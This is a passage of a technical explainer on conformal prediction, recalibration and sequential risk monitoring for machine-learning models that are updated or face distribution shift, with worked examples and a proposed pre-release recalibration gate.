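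The conversion needs only harmless examples, which are plentiful, but it takes about 64,000 of them to get within 25% of the 0.1% target. On credit-card transactions, the false alarm rate at that setting was 0.1005% on data not used in the fitting. Berlin tested a single detector, so the experiment doesn't show how well the scale holds from one release to the next. A developer also has to test separately how many attacks the new model catches, because a fixed false alarm rate doesn't measure that.

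Language models that grade other systems' work pose a harder problem. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), the update from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 shifted the severity of essay grades by 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. An update to Amazon's Nova Lite shifted it by 125 points in the opposite direction. After either update, a pass mark fitted to the old grader would admit a very different set of essays, and nobody could have predicted the direction of the shift.

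Refitting a threshold helps when the update has mainly changed the scale of the grader's scores. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had successive versions of several models score the same research proposals. Replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 changed the verdict at a fixed cut-off for 33% of the proposals, and an order-preserving correction fitted on 48 examples reduced this to 19%. No correction could have worked for Mistral Small, because version 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score and no threshold can separate proposals with identical scores. Its written comments still addressed the specifics of each proposal.

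## Keeping coverage when the data shift

Refitting a threshold on stored examples restores coverage after an update only if those examples still resemble the inputs the system receives. When the inputs change as well, the remedy depends on what the operator knows, such as how common each kind of input has become, how the system chose its own inputs, or which recent predictions were correct. If the operator knows none of these and can assume nothing about the shift, they can't guarantee prediction sets that are both reliable and small.

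### Weighting the calibration scores

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) introduced weighted conformal prediction in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*. It uses the same scores as split conformal prediction but counts each one by its importance weight w, the ratio of new to old frequency for that kind of input. For a new input x, the threshold is the smallest calibration score s at which

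(total weight of examples with scores up to s) / (total weight of all examples + w(x)) ≥ 1 − α

The extra w(x) is the weight on the new input's own score. That score is unknown, so the method treats it as infinitely large. With equal weights, this is the ordinary rule.

In the earlier example of covariate shift, night photographs of road signs have become more common. Each of the 800 day photographs has a weight of 0.5, and each of the 200 night photographs has a weight of 3. We assume the true answers have only four different scores.

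| Score | Day | Night | Running count | Running weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 730 | 90 | 820 | 635 |
| 0.80 | 40 | 50 | 910 | 805 |
| 0.90 | 20 | 40 | 970 | 935 |
| 0.97 | 10 | 20 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

For 90% coverage, the ordinary method uses the 901st smallest score, 0.80, as its threshold. On the new mix, that threshold covers only 80.5% of true answers. The weighted method raises the threshold to 0.90, the first score at which the ratio for a night photograph exceeds 0.9 (935 / 1,003). The sets then include every answer with a probability of at least 0.10 instead of 0.20, and coverage rises to 93.5%.

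A shift can also make the old sets too large. If the system stopped working at night, each day photograph would have a weight of 1.25 and each night photograph 0. The weighted threshold would fall to 0.60, while the old threshold would cover 96% of the day photographs with larger sets than necessary. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that a shift towards easier inputs gives more weight to small scores, which lowers the correct threshold.

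Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, with an artificial shift in the test inputs. Across 5,000 random splits of the data, ordinary 90% intervals covered 90.2% of the unshifted measurements but only 82.2% of the shifted ones. Using the true weights raised coverage of the shifted measurements to 90.8%. Estimated weights gave similar coverage, 91.0%, and needed no new labels. The researchers estimated them by training a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of being new, its weight is p / (1 − p), up to a constant that cancels out.

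Those data had only five input variables. With images or text, a classifier may separate old from new inputs almost perfectly, which makes the weights extreme. Even with five variables, one type of classifier sometimes gave an input a 100% probability of being new. That would have made the weight infinite, so the researchers capped the classifier's probabilities. At a 90% target, any new input whose weight exceeds a ninth of the calibration set's total weight gets a set containing every possible answer, which reflects the uncertainty but doesn't help anyone decide.

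The weights also can't correct for a change in the relation between inputs and answers, or for a change of model. A new model must rescore the calibration examples before the weights are applied.

For slow drift of an unknown kind, *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) proposes weights fixed in advance, which can favour recent examples. Angelopoulos and Bates give the resulting guarantee:

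coverage ≥ 1 − α − 2 Σ v(i) ε(i)

where v(i) is the normalised weight of example i and ε(i) is the total variation distance between its distribution and that of the new input. If every ε is at most 0.02, a 90% target gives at least 86%. Nobody knows the ε values in practice, so an operator has to guess how fast the data are drifting. Faster discounting also leaves less data. If each weight is 0.99 times the next, the effective sample size never exceeds about 200, however long the history.

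### When the system chose its own inputs

Weighted conformal prediction assumes that the new inputs don't depend on the calibration data. This assumption fails under feedback covariate shift, as in the earlier example of the engineer who designs proteins with a trained model. If one protein's measurement is too high by chance, the model predicts higher values for similar proteins, so the next design is more likely to be one of them.

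To correct for this, Fannjiang and colleagues ask, for each training example, how likely the design procedure would have been to propose it if it had been the new protein. For every candidate value y of the new protein's fitness, they add the new protein with value y to the data, leave out example i, and give example i the weight

w(i) = p_new(x(i), given the altered data) / p_old(x(i))

The prediction set contains every y whose score is below the weighted threshold. Its coverage is at least 1 − α for any prediction algorithm, provided that every protein the procedure might propose could also have appeared in the training data.

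The engineer can calculate p_new because she chose the design procedure. In Fannjiang and colleagues' tests, the probability of proposing a protein was proportional to exp(λ × predicted fitness). With λ = 6, one extra unit of predicted fitness makes a protein about 400 times as likely to be proposed. A larger λ therefore leads to proteins further from the training data, where the prediction sets tend to be larger.

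The main obstacle is computation. With 96 measured proteins and the 111 candidate values used in the tests, a direct calculation would require training 97 × 111 = 10,767 models. For some simple models, algebra reduces this to 97, but even that is infeasible for a large network. A developer can instead keep the calibration examples out of training. Once the model is fixed, those examples no longer influence which inputs it selects, so the ordinary weighted method applies again.

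That covers one round of design. An agent that keeps learning from its own choices creates a longer chain of dependence, and Prinster and colleagues prove that valid prediction sets exist for it too. Suppose someone knows the n calibration examples and the new one but not which of them came last. The weight of example i is the probability that it did:

w(i) = (sum of f over orderings with i last) / (sum of f over all orderings)

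Here f is the joint probability density of the whole sequence. If the data are exchangeable, each weight is 1/(n + 1), and the result is ordinary conformal prediction. The theorem assumes only that f exists.

It is impractical in general because f is usually unknown and there are (n + 1)! orderings, or about 5 × 10^19 for 20 calibration examples. The problem becomes manageable when an agent picks its inputs with known probabilities and the relation between inputs and outcomes doesn't change, because the unknown part of f is then the same in every ordering and cancels. With 32 initial examples and ten rounds of choices, there are still about 5 × 10^15 combinations, so Prinster and colleagues use only the most recent rounds, which reduces the number to 68,880 if they use three.

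This shortcut gives up the exact guarantee, but it worked in tests. When a small neural network designed fluorescent proteins, the three- or four-round correction kept coverage at the target throughout ten rounds, while ordinary conformal prediction and the one-round correction both fell below it. Some intervals were infinitely wide, but limiting how strongly the agent could favour some inputs over others kept them finite.

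A deployed system could use the method if it made its choices with some randomness and recorded the probability of each one. If it always took the option with the highest estimate, most calibration examples would have a weight of zero, and the prediction sets would usually contain everything. The theorem also assumes that the order of the data doesn't affect a model trained on its own calibration examples, which is false for algorithms that learn step by step. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) credits Barber and Tibshirani with extending the theory to such algorithms in 2025.

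### Adaptive conformal inference

An operator who can't model the shift can still correct for it afterwards, if true answers arrive. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed error rate α with a setting α(t) that moves after each prediction:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t))

err(t) is 1 if the prediction set missed the true answer and 0 if it contained it. The next set uses the threshold for an error rate of α(t+1). With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.02, a miss lowers α(t) by 0.018, which widens the next set, and a hit raises it by 0.002. One miss therefore cancels out nine hits.

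Suppose an update has made a model overconfident, so that the true miss rate is always twice α(t). The system starts at α(t) = 0.1, so it initially misses 20% of the time. On average, the distance between α(t) and the correct setting of 0.05 shrinks by 4% with each prediction. After 50 predictions, the miss rate has fallen to about 11%.

The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After T predictions,

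α(T+1) − α(1) = γ × (αT − number of misses)

The left side can't grow without limit. If α(t) falls below zero, the set contains every answer, so the next prediction can't miss and α(t) rises. If α(t) goes above one, the set is empty, so the next prediction must miss and α(t) falls. Gibbs and Candès conclude that the share of misses differs from α by at most

(max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (γT)

With the values above, that is 46/T, or 4.6 percentage points after 1,000 predictions and about half a point after 10,000.

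This argument doesn't depend on the model or the distribution of the data, so both may change at every step. Gibbs and Candès explicitly allow the scores and thresholds to be refitted each time. They tested the method by predicting stock-market volatility with a model refitted every day on the latest 1,250 trading days. Coverage over two-year periods stayed within the range expected from chance, while with a fixed α(t) it departed from 90% for long periods. The four stocks they show in detail are ones where the fixed α(t) clearly failed, but the adaptive method performed well on all twelve they examined.

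*Green SARC* (Besanson, 2026) uses the same rule to forecast how many tokens an AI agent's next action will consume, and reports that the rule restores coverage when the workload changes. The rule is easy to apply here because the true count is available as soon as the action ends.

The guarantee of adaptive conformal inference is weak over short periods. With γ = 0.02, the bound on the gap between actual and target coverage is 66 percentage points after 70 predictions. In an experiment by Prinster and colleagues, where a model chose which examples to have labelled, adaptive conformal inference lost coverage during 70 rounds, while their own method didn't. The bound would allow such a loss.

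The guarantee also does not apply to any particular moment. If 200 easy questions in a row produced no misses, α(t) would rise from 0.1 to 0.5. A sudden change in the inputs could then cause 28 consecutive misses before the sets widened to include everything. A larger γ speeds up the response to a real change but makes the sets fluctuate more when nothing has changed. Gibbs and Candès chose 0.005 for their experiments, which makes the sets fluctuate less but the bound nearly four times as loose.

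Coverage can also differ between groups of inputs, as it does with a pooled threshold. An operator can run a separate α(t) for each known group, but each is then updated only on that group's cases. A group that makes up 1% of the traffic has 100 cases after 10,000 predictions, so its bound is still 46 points.

Prediction sets can have perfect long-run coverage and still not be useful. A system would reach 90% coverage if it returned a set of every possible answer nine times out of ten and an empty set the other time. Operators should therefore track the size of the sets as well as their coverage.

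### Missing, late and wrong labels

Most deployed systems learn the truth about only some of their predictions. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, adapt the method for robots that get occasional corrections from a person. Their main version adjusts the score threshold directly, and they also derive one for adaptive conformal inference. In both, the system updates only when it sees a label, and divides the step by p, the probability of seeing one:

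α(t+1) = α(t) + (γ/p) × (α − err(t)) if the label arrives, and α(t+1) = α(t) if it doesn't

With p = 0.1, an observed miss lowers α(t) by 0.18 and an observed hit raises it by 0.02. The average change is the same as with complete labels, but each update is ten times as large. When Zhao and colleagues predicted Amazon's share price with 10% of the labels, small and medium steps gave narrow intervals with coverage near the 90% target. Large steps gave much wider intervals.

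The stated guarantee bounds the miss rate in every run, but it can only hold on average over which labels arrive, since the threshold would never move if, by chance, none did. The operator also has to know p, and labels must be equally likely to arrive whether the set was right or wrong. Suppose users respond to 40% of hits but only 10% of misses, and the system treats the two alike. The rule settles when misses make up a tenth of the responses, which happens at a true miss rate of 31%. If users instead respond to 10% of hits and 40% of misses, it settles at a true miss rate of 2.7%, with sets that are much too wide.

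Sometimes a weaker signal than the full label is enough. The update uses only err(t), which can be computed when a user picks the right answer from a displayed list or says that none is right. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) develops a method for changing data streams in which the true label is revealed only when the prediction set contains it.

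When labels arrive late, the system can also overshoot, because it issues several predictions before it can measure the effect of a correction (*Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization*, 2026). Suppose each label for the overconfident model above arrives 50 predictions late. The first 50 updates are all based on the original miss rate of 20%, so on average they lower α(t) from 0.10 to 0, well past the correct 0.05.

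One remedy for delayed labels, from *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026), is to run as many copies of the algorithm as there are steps in the longest delay and use them in turn. Each copy then receives the label for its last prediction before making the next, but learns from only a fraction of the data. An operator may also be unable to track every pending case, so that some labels are lost for good. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) studies this problem and gives medical follow-up and slow human checking of answers as examples.

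Random mistakes in the labels tend to widen the sets. Suppose 10% of the labels are replaced by random choices from 100 possible answers, and the sets contain five answers on average. Most of the random labels fall outside the sets and count as misses, so the rule widens the sets until they contain the true answer 99.4% of the time. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows how to remove this error when the noise is uniform and its rate is known. A model's own mistakes, however, are not random, and they lower coverage.

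### The model's own answers as labels

Suppose a system has no true labels and uses its own top answer to calculate err(t). That answer always has the lowest score, so every non-empty set contains it. The system records a hit every time until α(t) rises enough to make some sets empty. The rule then settles where 10% of the sets are empty and the other 90% contain the model's top answer.

The proof of the long-run guarantee still works, but it now applies to how often the set contains the model's own answer. If the model's confidence is always above 0.5, each set contains at most one answer by this stage. True coverage is then at most the model's accuracy and at least 10 points below it. That means between 50% and 60% for a model with 60% accuracy, and between 0% and 10% for a model with 10% accuracy. In both cases, the operator would see measured coverage hold steady at 90%. If the model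 also trained on these answers, it could become certain of its mistakes without changing that figure.

In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) measured this effect with fixed rather than adaptive thresholds. They applied noise and other changes to images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and to CIFAR-100, and aimed for 80% coverage. Each cell in the table gives coverage, then the average number of answers per set.

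| Source of the threshold | MNIST, strong shift | CIFAR-100, mild shift | CIFAR-100, strong shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old labelled images | 23.9%, 0.4 | 75.4%, 4.5 | 56.0%, 5.0 |
| Model's own top answers | 33.4%, 0.8 | 42.0%, 0.8 | 26.4%, 0.8 |
| Own answers, random where uncertain | 52.5%, 2.3 | 93.1%, 15.2 | 86.1%, 24.6 |
| ECP | 61.7%, 3.1 | 94.8%, 17.3 | 84.2%, 20.5 |
| WQLCP | 96.9%, 8.9 | 99.0%, 37.9 | 95.3%, 46.1 |
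| True labels for the new images | 80.3%, 5.5 | 79.6%, 5.8 | 79.7%, 17.1 |

With the model's own answers, the average set size was about 0.8 in every column, because four in five inputs got a single answer and the rest got none. On CIFAR-100, this was far worse than keeping the old threshold.

Siahkali and colleagues keep the model's answer when its entropy is low and substitute a random class when it is high. Random classes usually have high scores, so they raise the threshold. They choose the entropy cut-off using old labelled images. The method came close to the target in some settings but overshot or undershot it in others. On mildly shifted CIFAR-100 images, its sets were more than twice as large as those based on true labels, and on strongly shifted digits, its coverage was still 27 points too low.

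ECP and WQLCP are earlier methods that also work without new labels. ECP adjusts the scores using the model's entropy, and WQLCP uses how well another network can reconstruct the image. WQLCP exceeded the target in all three columns, but on the digits it did so by returning nearly nine of the ten possible answers.

### What unlabelled inputs cannot reveal

These mixed results partly reflect a limit on what any method can do. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove that when coverage is considered separately for each class, no method can work for every shift, even with unlimited labelled old data and unlimited unlabelled new inputs.

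The proof compares two possible worlds with identical inputs. Suppose a hospital starts to receive scans of an unfamiliar kind, and its model gives them a low probability of showing a certain disease. In one world these patients don't have the disease, and in the other they do. A method without labels produces the same sets in both worlds, however many scans it is given. If it leaves the disease out, the sets miss the correct diagnosis in the second world, and if it includes the disease, the sets are needlessly large in the first.

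The result doesn't rule out methods that assume something about the shift. Under covariate shift, for example, the old labels still show how inputs relate to answers, so weighting works. If only the frequencies of the classes have changed, thresholds set separately for each class on the old data remain valid. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) uses the scores of unlabelled test inputs to bound the loss of coverage, and its method substantially reduced that loss in experiments. But an operator can't confirm from unlabelled data alone that the assumption behind such a method holds.

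Han and colleagues also calculate how many new labels their procedure needs to be 95% sure that every class has at least 90% coverage. It needs at least 57 labelled examples per class with 10 classes, and 79 per class with 100, before it can set any finite thresholds. Even then, the thresholds may be much too high. Halving the error in the thresholds takes about four times as many labels. Rare classes require more labelling when the examples come from ordinary traffic. If a class makes up 1% of the inputs, finding 79 examples of it means labelling about 7,900 inputs.

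## Monitoring a model that keeps changing

An operator who collects labels from live traffic still has to decide when a rise in errors is large enough to act on. Error rates fluctuate by chance, so an operator who reacts to every rise will take working models offline. Statisticians therefore usually set the acceptable probability of a false alarm first, then look for the method that detects real harm soonest.

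### Why daily checks raise false alarms

An operator could compute a confidence interval for the error rate every day and raise an alarm when the whole interval lies above an acceptable limit. If the true error rate is exactly at the limit, each check at the 5% level has a 5% chance of giving a false alarm, provided the operator chose the sample size beforehand. A year of daily checks, each on new data, would therefore produce about 18 false alarms on average. Farran (2026) makes the same point about daily tests of calibration in *When Your Model Stops Working*.

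If the operator pools all the data since launch, successive checks overlap, but each one still gives the interval another opportunity to cross the limit by chance. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this by recomputing an ordinary lower bound at the 10% level as each stream grew to 1,000 observations. The share of streams with a false alarm quickly passed 10%. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, repeated a 5% test on a rolling window with every new observation, and it raised an alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

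The operator could make each check stricter so that all future checks share one 5% allowance. This is valid, but it doesn't account for the overlap between checks, so it detects real problems later than necessary.

A confidence sequence solves the problem more efficiently. It is a series of intervals, one for each moment, built so that the probability that every interval contains the true value is at least a chosen level, such as 95%. This guarantee holds however often the operator checks the results.

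One way to build a confidence sequence is to imagine a gambler betting against a claim. Suppose the claim is that a model's error rate is at most 10%. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money, which doubles with every error and shrinks by a ninth with every right answer. If the error rate is exactly 10%, the average multiplier is

0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1

so the gambler's wealth doesn't grow on average. A result called Ville's inequality says that such wealth has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. An alarm at 20 units therefore has a false-alarm probability of at most 5%, however long the system runs. Placing similar bets against every possible error rate, and keeping the rates that the gambler hasn't yet refuted, gives the confidence sequence.

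The same arithmetic gives the detection delay. If the true error rate is 20%, the logarithm of the gambler's wealth grows by about 0.044 per prediction, and the wealth reaches 20 units after roughly 70 predictions. If the true rate is 12%, even the best bet takes about 1,400 predictions to reach 20 units. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) proves that no method can be much faster on average when the limit on false alarms is strict. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds that the expected delay shrinks as the harm grows.

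### Comparing live loss with the original loss

Podkopaev and Ramdas raise an alarm at the first time t when

L(t) > U + ε

U is an upper confidence bound on the model's original loss, computed once from labelled examples held out before deployment. L(t) is the lower end of a confidence sequence for the running loss, the average expected loss over all predictions since deployment. The tolerance ε is the increase in loss the operator will accept. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the two bounds' error probabilities. The loss must have a fixed range and the examples must be independent, but the inputs may drift in any way and the labels may arrive late.

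The choice of loss determines what the rule can detect. A rule that tracks classification error would miss the update in the worked example at the start, which changed only the confidences. The Brier score does respond to such an update, but it rose by only 0.024 in that example, so a rule with a tolerance of 0.05 would never raise an alarm. An operator can also monitor how often prediction sets miss the true answer. When Podkopaev and Ramdas did this on images with added fog, only the heaviest fog consistently raised the miss rate enough for an alarm.

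A running average reacts slowly after a long good period. Suppose a model's error rate is 10% over 9,000 predictions, then jumps to 30%. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points and another 2.5 for uncertainty about the original loss, the alarm threshold is 17.5%. The average takes 5,400 more predictions to reach it, even before allowing for chance. One remedy is to start a new test at every time step, but this limits only how often false alarms occur, not the probability of ever having one. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) instead tests whether the expected loss exceeds a fixed limit at any moment.

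### Replacing labels with uncertainty

The rule extends easily to a model that updates itself, provided labels arrive. L(t) then averages the losses of whichever version made each prediction, while U still describes the original model. Test-time adaptation usually has no labels, however. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, therefore use the model's uncertainty, defined as one minus its confidence, and flag every prediction whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. For any classifier,

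error rate = share flagged − share flagged but right + share unflagged but wrong

Without labels, only the share flagged is visible in live traffic. Schirmer and colleagues take the share flagged but right from the original labelled data and leave out the last term. For classification error, this gives essentially

running error ≥ live share flagged − original share flagged but right

Suppose the original model flagged 150 of 1,000 labelled examples and was right on 60 of those, or 6% of the total. If the adapted models flag 30% of live inputs, the running error is at least 24%, provided the share of inputs that are flagged but right exceeds 6% by no more than the share that are unflagged and wrong.

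Methods such as Tent lower uncertainty across all predictions, so a fixed threshold would flag fewer and fewer of them. After each update, Schirmer and colleagues therefore run the new model on the same labelled source data and choose the threshold with the best F1 score for separating wrong answers from right ones.

The experiments used 1,000 labelled examples, a tolerance of 0.05 for classification error and 0.01 for the Brier score, and a generous 20% limit on the total probability of a false alarm. With the strongest image noise, the alarm sounded in under 25 steps for all the adaptation methods in the main comparison. No alarm sounded on unshifted images, or on satellite photographs where the error rose but stayed within the tolerance. When the noise increased gradually, the label-free bound stayed close to one computed with true labels. Using uncertainty directly as an estimate of the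 loss failed in all but one case.

They also made Tent collapse on mildly noisy images by setting a very high learning rate. The monitor raised an alarm shortly afterwards, even with a tolerance of 0.2.

The monitoring method failed for T3A and STAD, which adapt only a classifier's last layer. Both rescale the weights for each class at every step, which at first makes the uncertainties nearly equal for all images. The bound became so loose that no alarm sounded under severe noise. Replacing uncertainty with an image's distance from the nearest class representation gave a tighter bound.

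### How far a model's own confidence can be trusted

A monitor that relies on a model's own confidence will miss mistakes the model has learned to be certain of. Refitting the threshold solves part of this. If an update acts like a lower temperature on a two-class problem, the refitted threshold flags the same predictions as before. The method doesn't need calibrated probabilities, but uncertainty must be higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

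But the refitting uses source data, and the ranking may be much worse on new inputs. Suppose the adapted model flags only 5% of live predictions, 4 points of them wrong and 1 point right, and is confidently wrong on another 40%. Its error rate is 4% + 40% = 44%, while the bound is 5% − 6% = −1%. The key assumption still holds comfortably, because it protects only against false alarms. Confident mistakes make the bound harder to violate, but they also make the monitor less likely to raise an alarm.

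The detection of collapse is weaker evidence than it seems, because it probably depended mostly on the labelled source images. A collapsed model gets nearly all of those wrong too, so the threshold with the best F1 score flags nearly everything. An operator could have found the same fault by measuring accuracy on those 1,000 images.

Schirmer and colleagues found that the assumption held at most time steps for adapted models, with slight violations early in some runs. It failed throughout for the unadapted model under the strongest noise. They could check this only because they had labels for the test data, and they acknowledge that a deployed system without labels cannot.

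### Detecting change and detecting harm

Some monitors test whether a model's outputs have changed, without estimating the loss at all. Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024), in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, record the entropies of the original model's predictions on ordinary inputs. For each new prediction, they compute u, the share of those original entropies that are no higher than the new one. If nothing has changed, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. An imaginary gambler's wealth is multiplied at each step by

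1 + b(u − 0.5)

where b lies between −2 and 2 and depends only on past results. With b = 1, an unusually uncertain prediction with u = 0.9 multiplies the wealth by 1.4. A run of them is evidence that the entropies have shifted.

Bar and colleagues also use the bets to adapt the model, moving its entropies back towards their original distribution rather than minimising them. On unshifted images, this left ECE almost unchanged, while the entropy-minimising methods tended to raise it. On corrupted images, the method reached 67.4% accuracy, against 64.1% for the best competitor. Entropy matching therefore looks like a good way to adapt a model without inflating its confidence.

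The test is less useful for warning of harm. It detected even the mildest brightening of the images, and a change in how often each class occurs could trigger needless adaptation. The wealth also grew more slowly as the model adapted, because adaptation removes the differences in entropy that the test measures. The model's answers can still be wrong when the entropies match.

Farran's PITMonitor uses true outcomes and targets calibration directly, but it too detects only change, so a model that has been equally overconfident since launch triggers no alarm. For a model that predicts a range of values, PITMonitor records the probability the model gave to values at or below the actual outcome, and tests whether the distribution of these probabilities shifts. After a shift, new outcomes gradually join the reference data and weaken the signal, so PITMonitor may never detect a change that it misses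 early on.

Changes in the inputs are an equally unreliable sign of whether a model has become less accurate. Cao trained a model on Californian census data to predict income, then applied it in Washington, DC, and South Dakota. The average inputs shifted by similar amounts in both places, but the error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in Washington and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota.

### When the monitor adapts too

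Monitors can also fail when they share data with the learning process. *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied forecasting systems that use the same errors to update the model and to run a betting test. Each forecast covered 96 time steps, so consecutive forecasts shared 95 of their 96 true values. The test assumes exchangeable scores, which this overlap violates. In a simulation where nothing changed, reusing the true values raised the number of runs with false alarms from 2 or 3 to 58 or 59 out of 60.

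Some alarms did harm because the system responded to them by partly resetting the learner. In 60 of 450 runs with immediate feedback, the forecast errors grew out of control. Removing the reset reduced this to 1 run.

Adaptation also hid real changes. After a lasting shift, a monitor watching a frozen copy of the original model raised an alarm within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs, while the same monitor watching the adapted model never did. On four of the five data streams, the lack of an alarm was reasonable because adaptation had reduced the errors after the shift, but on the fifth it at least doubled them. An operator who runs a frozen copy alongside the live model gets a clearer signal of change and can test directly whether adaptation is helping.

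A monitor that keeps adjusting its own alarm threshold has a similar blind spot. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (Atarmla, 2026) analyses one that works much like adaptive conformal inference, holding alarms at a fixed long-run rate. If a fault permanently raises the monitored score by δ and the step size is η, the monitor produces about δ/η extra alarms in total. With δ = 1 and η = 0.05, that is 20, after which the alarm rate returns to normal even though the fault remains. If the score instead climbs by 0.0005 per step, a 10% alarm rate rises to 11% and stays there, however far the score climbs. The threshold moves with the drift, so operators of adaptive systems should track the threshold as well as the miss rate.

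### What a few audited labels add

A small random sample of true labels removes the need for the assumption that Schirmer and colleagues couldn't check. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine such a sample with labels predicted by a model. In its simplest form, their estimate is

loss = average predicted loss on unlabelled inputs + average (true loss − predicted loss) on labelled inputs

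Suppose the predicted labels imply a 12% error rate on the unlabelled inputs. On the audited sample they imply 11%, but the true rate is 18%, so they understate it by 7 percentage points. Adding those 7 points to the 12% gives an estimate of 19%. Poor predictions make the estimate noisier but don't bias it, so the predicted labels can even come from the model being tested.

With 1 labelled and 15 unlabelled images per step, the true error crossed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760 and a labels-only monitor at about step 800, while Schirmer and colleagues' label-free method never did. The deployed model was fixed, and the label-free method's threshold works least well in that setting. Most of the benefit evidently came from the labels, since adding predictions shortened the delay by only a fifth. Zhang and colleagues leave test-time adaptation to future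 work, but the correction should carry over if auditors keep sampling at random and score each answer before the model trains on it. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a software library with a similar monitor for generative AI, which works on weekly batches but needs enough human labels in each.

Sparse auditing lengthens the delay. If auditors check 1% of cases, collecting the 70 labels in the earlier betting example takes about 7,000 predictions. Cao lets a change in the inputs trigger intensive labelling, but bases the alarm only on the labels. Under natural harmful shifts, schedules that ignored the inputs took 3.4 to 19.5 times as long to raise an alarm. But the trigger rarely helps when errors rise without any change in the inputs, so Cao adds a background schedule of audits. The harmless shift to Washington also triggered requests for more than 99% of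 all labels.

The grader that produces the labels can drift as well, especially if it is a language model. Li has the current grader regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labelled examples. Changes in the product can't affect those examples, so a shift in their scores must come from the grader. In all 60 runs, this method detected a change of grader version without misattributing it to the product.

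When a model is replaced often, each version may be retired before much evidence accumulates against it. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) therefore carries one gambler's wealth over from version to version. Each new version gets a threshold fitted on fresh labelled examples and a certified upper limit on its miss rate, and the gambler bets that the miss rate exceeds the current limit. All the versions share a single error budget, because if 100 versions each had a 5% chance of a wrong limit, at least one limit would almost certainly be wrong.

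In replays of a language model's answers to exam questions, an alarm went off within 5,000 questions in all 210 runs with a harmful shift, and in none of the 222 runs with a harmless shift or no shift. When a weaker model replaced the original, its miss rate was 9.9% with a threshold fitted on its own scores and 16.4% with one fitted on the old model's, against a target of 10%. That test used 100 labelled examples per version, so a product updated every five hours, like Cursor's Composer, would need nearly 500 new labels a day. With only 100 examples, the certified limit was 17.5%, and even the 16.4% miss rate would have been too low to trigger an alarm.

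## How a recalibration gate would work

Monitoring finds a fault only after the faulty version has started to act. A recalibration gate tests each new version before release and refits its confidence if necessary.

### The procedure

The gate needs two sets of recent labelled examples, and the model must not have trained on either. The developer then takes these steps:

1. Freeze the candidate, including its weights, prompts, tools and stored notes.
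2. Run it on the first set, the calibration set, and record its confidence in each answer and whether the answer was right.
3. Refit the temperature and any thresholds on those records.
4. Run the refitted candidate on the second set, the test set, and compare the results with limits chosen in advance.
5. If it passes, let it handle a small share of live cases, then gradually more.
6. Keep the old version ready, with its own temperature and thresholds, and return to it if alarms after release indicate harm.

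For conformal thresholds, steps 2 and 3 amount to the calibration replay of Shihab and colleagues. Step 4 adds the option to reject the update.

Freezing has to cover everything that shapes the system's behaviour, because changing any part can change its error rate. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) cites an agent that tests scientific hypotheses and should raise false alarms at most 10% of the time. Replacing the agent's Claude Sonnet 3.5 model with Claude Haiku 3.5 increased its false alarm rate from 8.2% to 78% on one benchmark.

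The staged release tests for problems that stored examples can't reveal, such as the effect of the system's own actions on later outcomes. The old thresholds must be kept with the old weights, because restoring only the weights creates a new mismatch. The old version may also have become less reliable if use has changed since its last test.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) outlined a similar cycle for medical software in 2019. As Feng (2020) describes in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, the manufacturer proposes a modification and locks it, a policy agreed in advance determines whether it is approved, and the next round uses new monitoring data.

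### What to measure

| Measurement | Problem it can reveal | Can refitting repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| New temperature compared with the old one | The update sharpened or softened the probabilities | Yes |
| Average confidence minus accuracy, by group | Overconfidence or underconfidence in that group | Usually |
| Coverage, by task or group | Stale conformal thresholds | Yes, though the sets may grow |
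| AUROC | Confidence no longer separates right answers from wrong ones | No |
| Error rate above the action threshold | Confident mistakes | Only if a stricter threshold excludes them |

The temperature is worth recording even when the refitted model passes. If the temperature rises with every update, the learning process is still inflating confidence, and the correction keeps users from seeing it.

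Refitting can't restore lost discrimination because it only rescales the confidences. In *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, Liu (2026) refitted models that predict ad clicks, and the AUROC never changed by more than 0.0002 in 48 refits. A model that reports its average accuracy for every answer, as in the first section's example, would still pass any limit on overall calibration error. The developer should train a candidate that fails on AUROC further or reject it.

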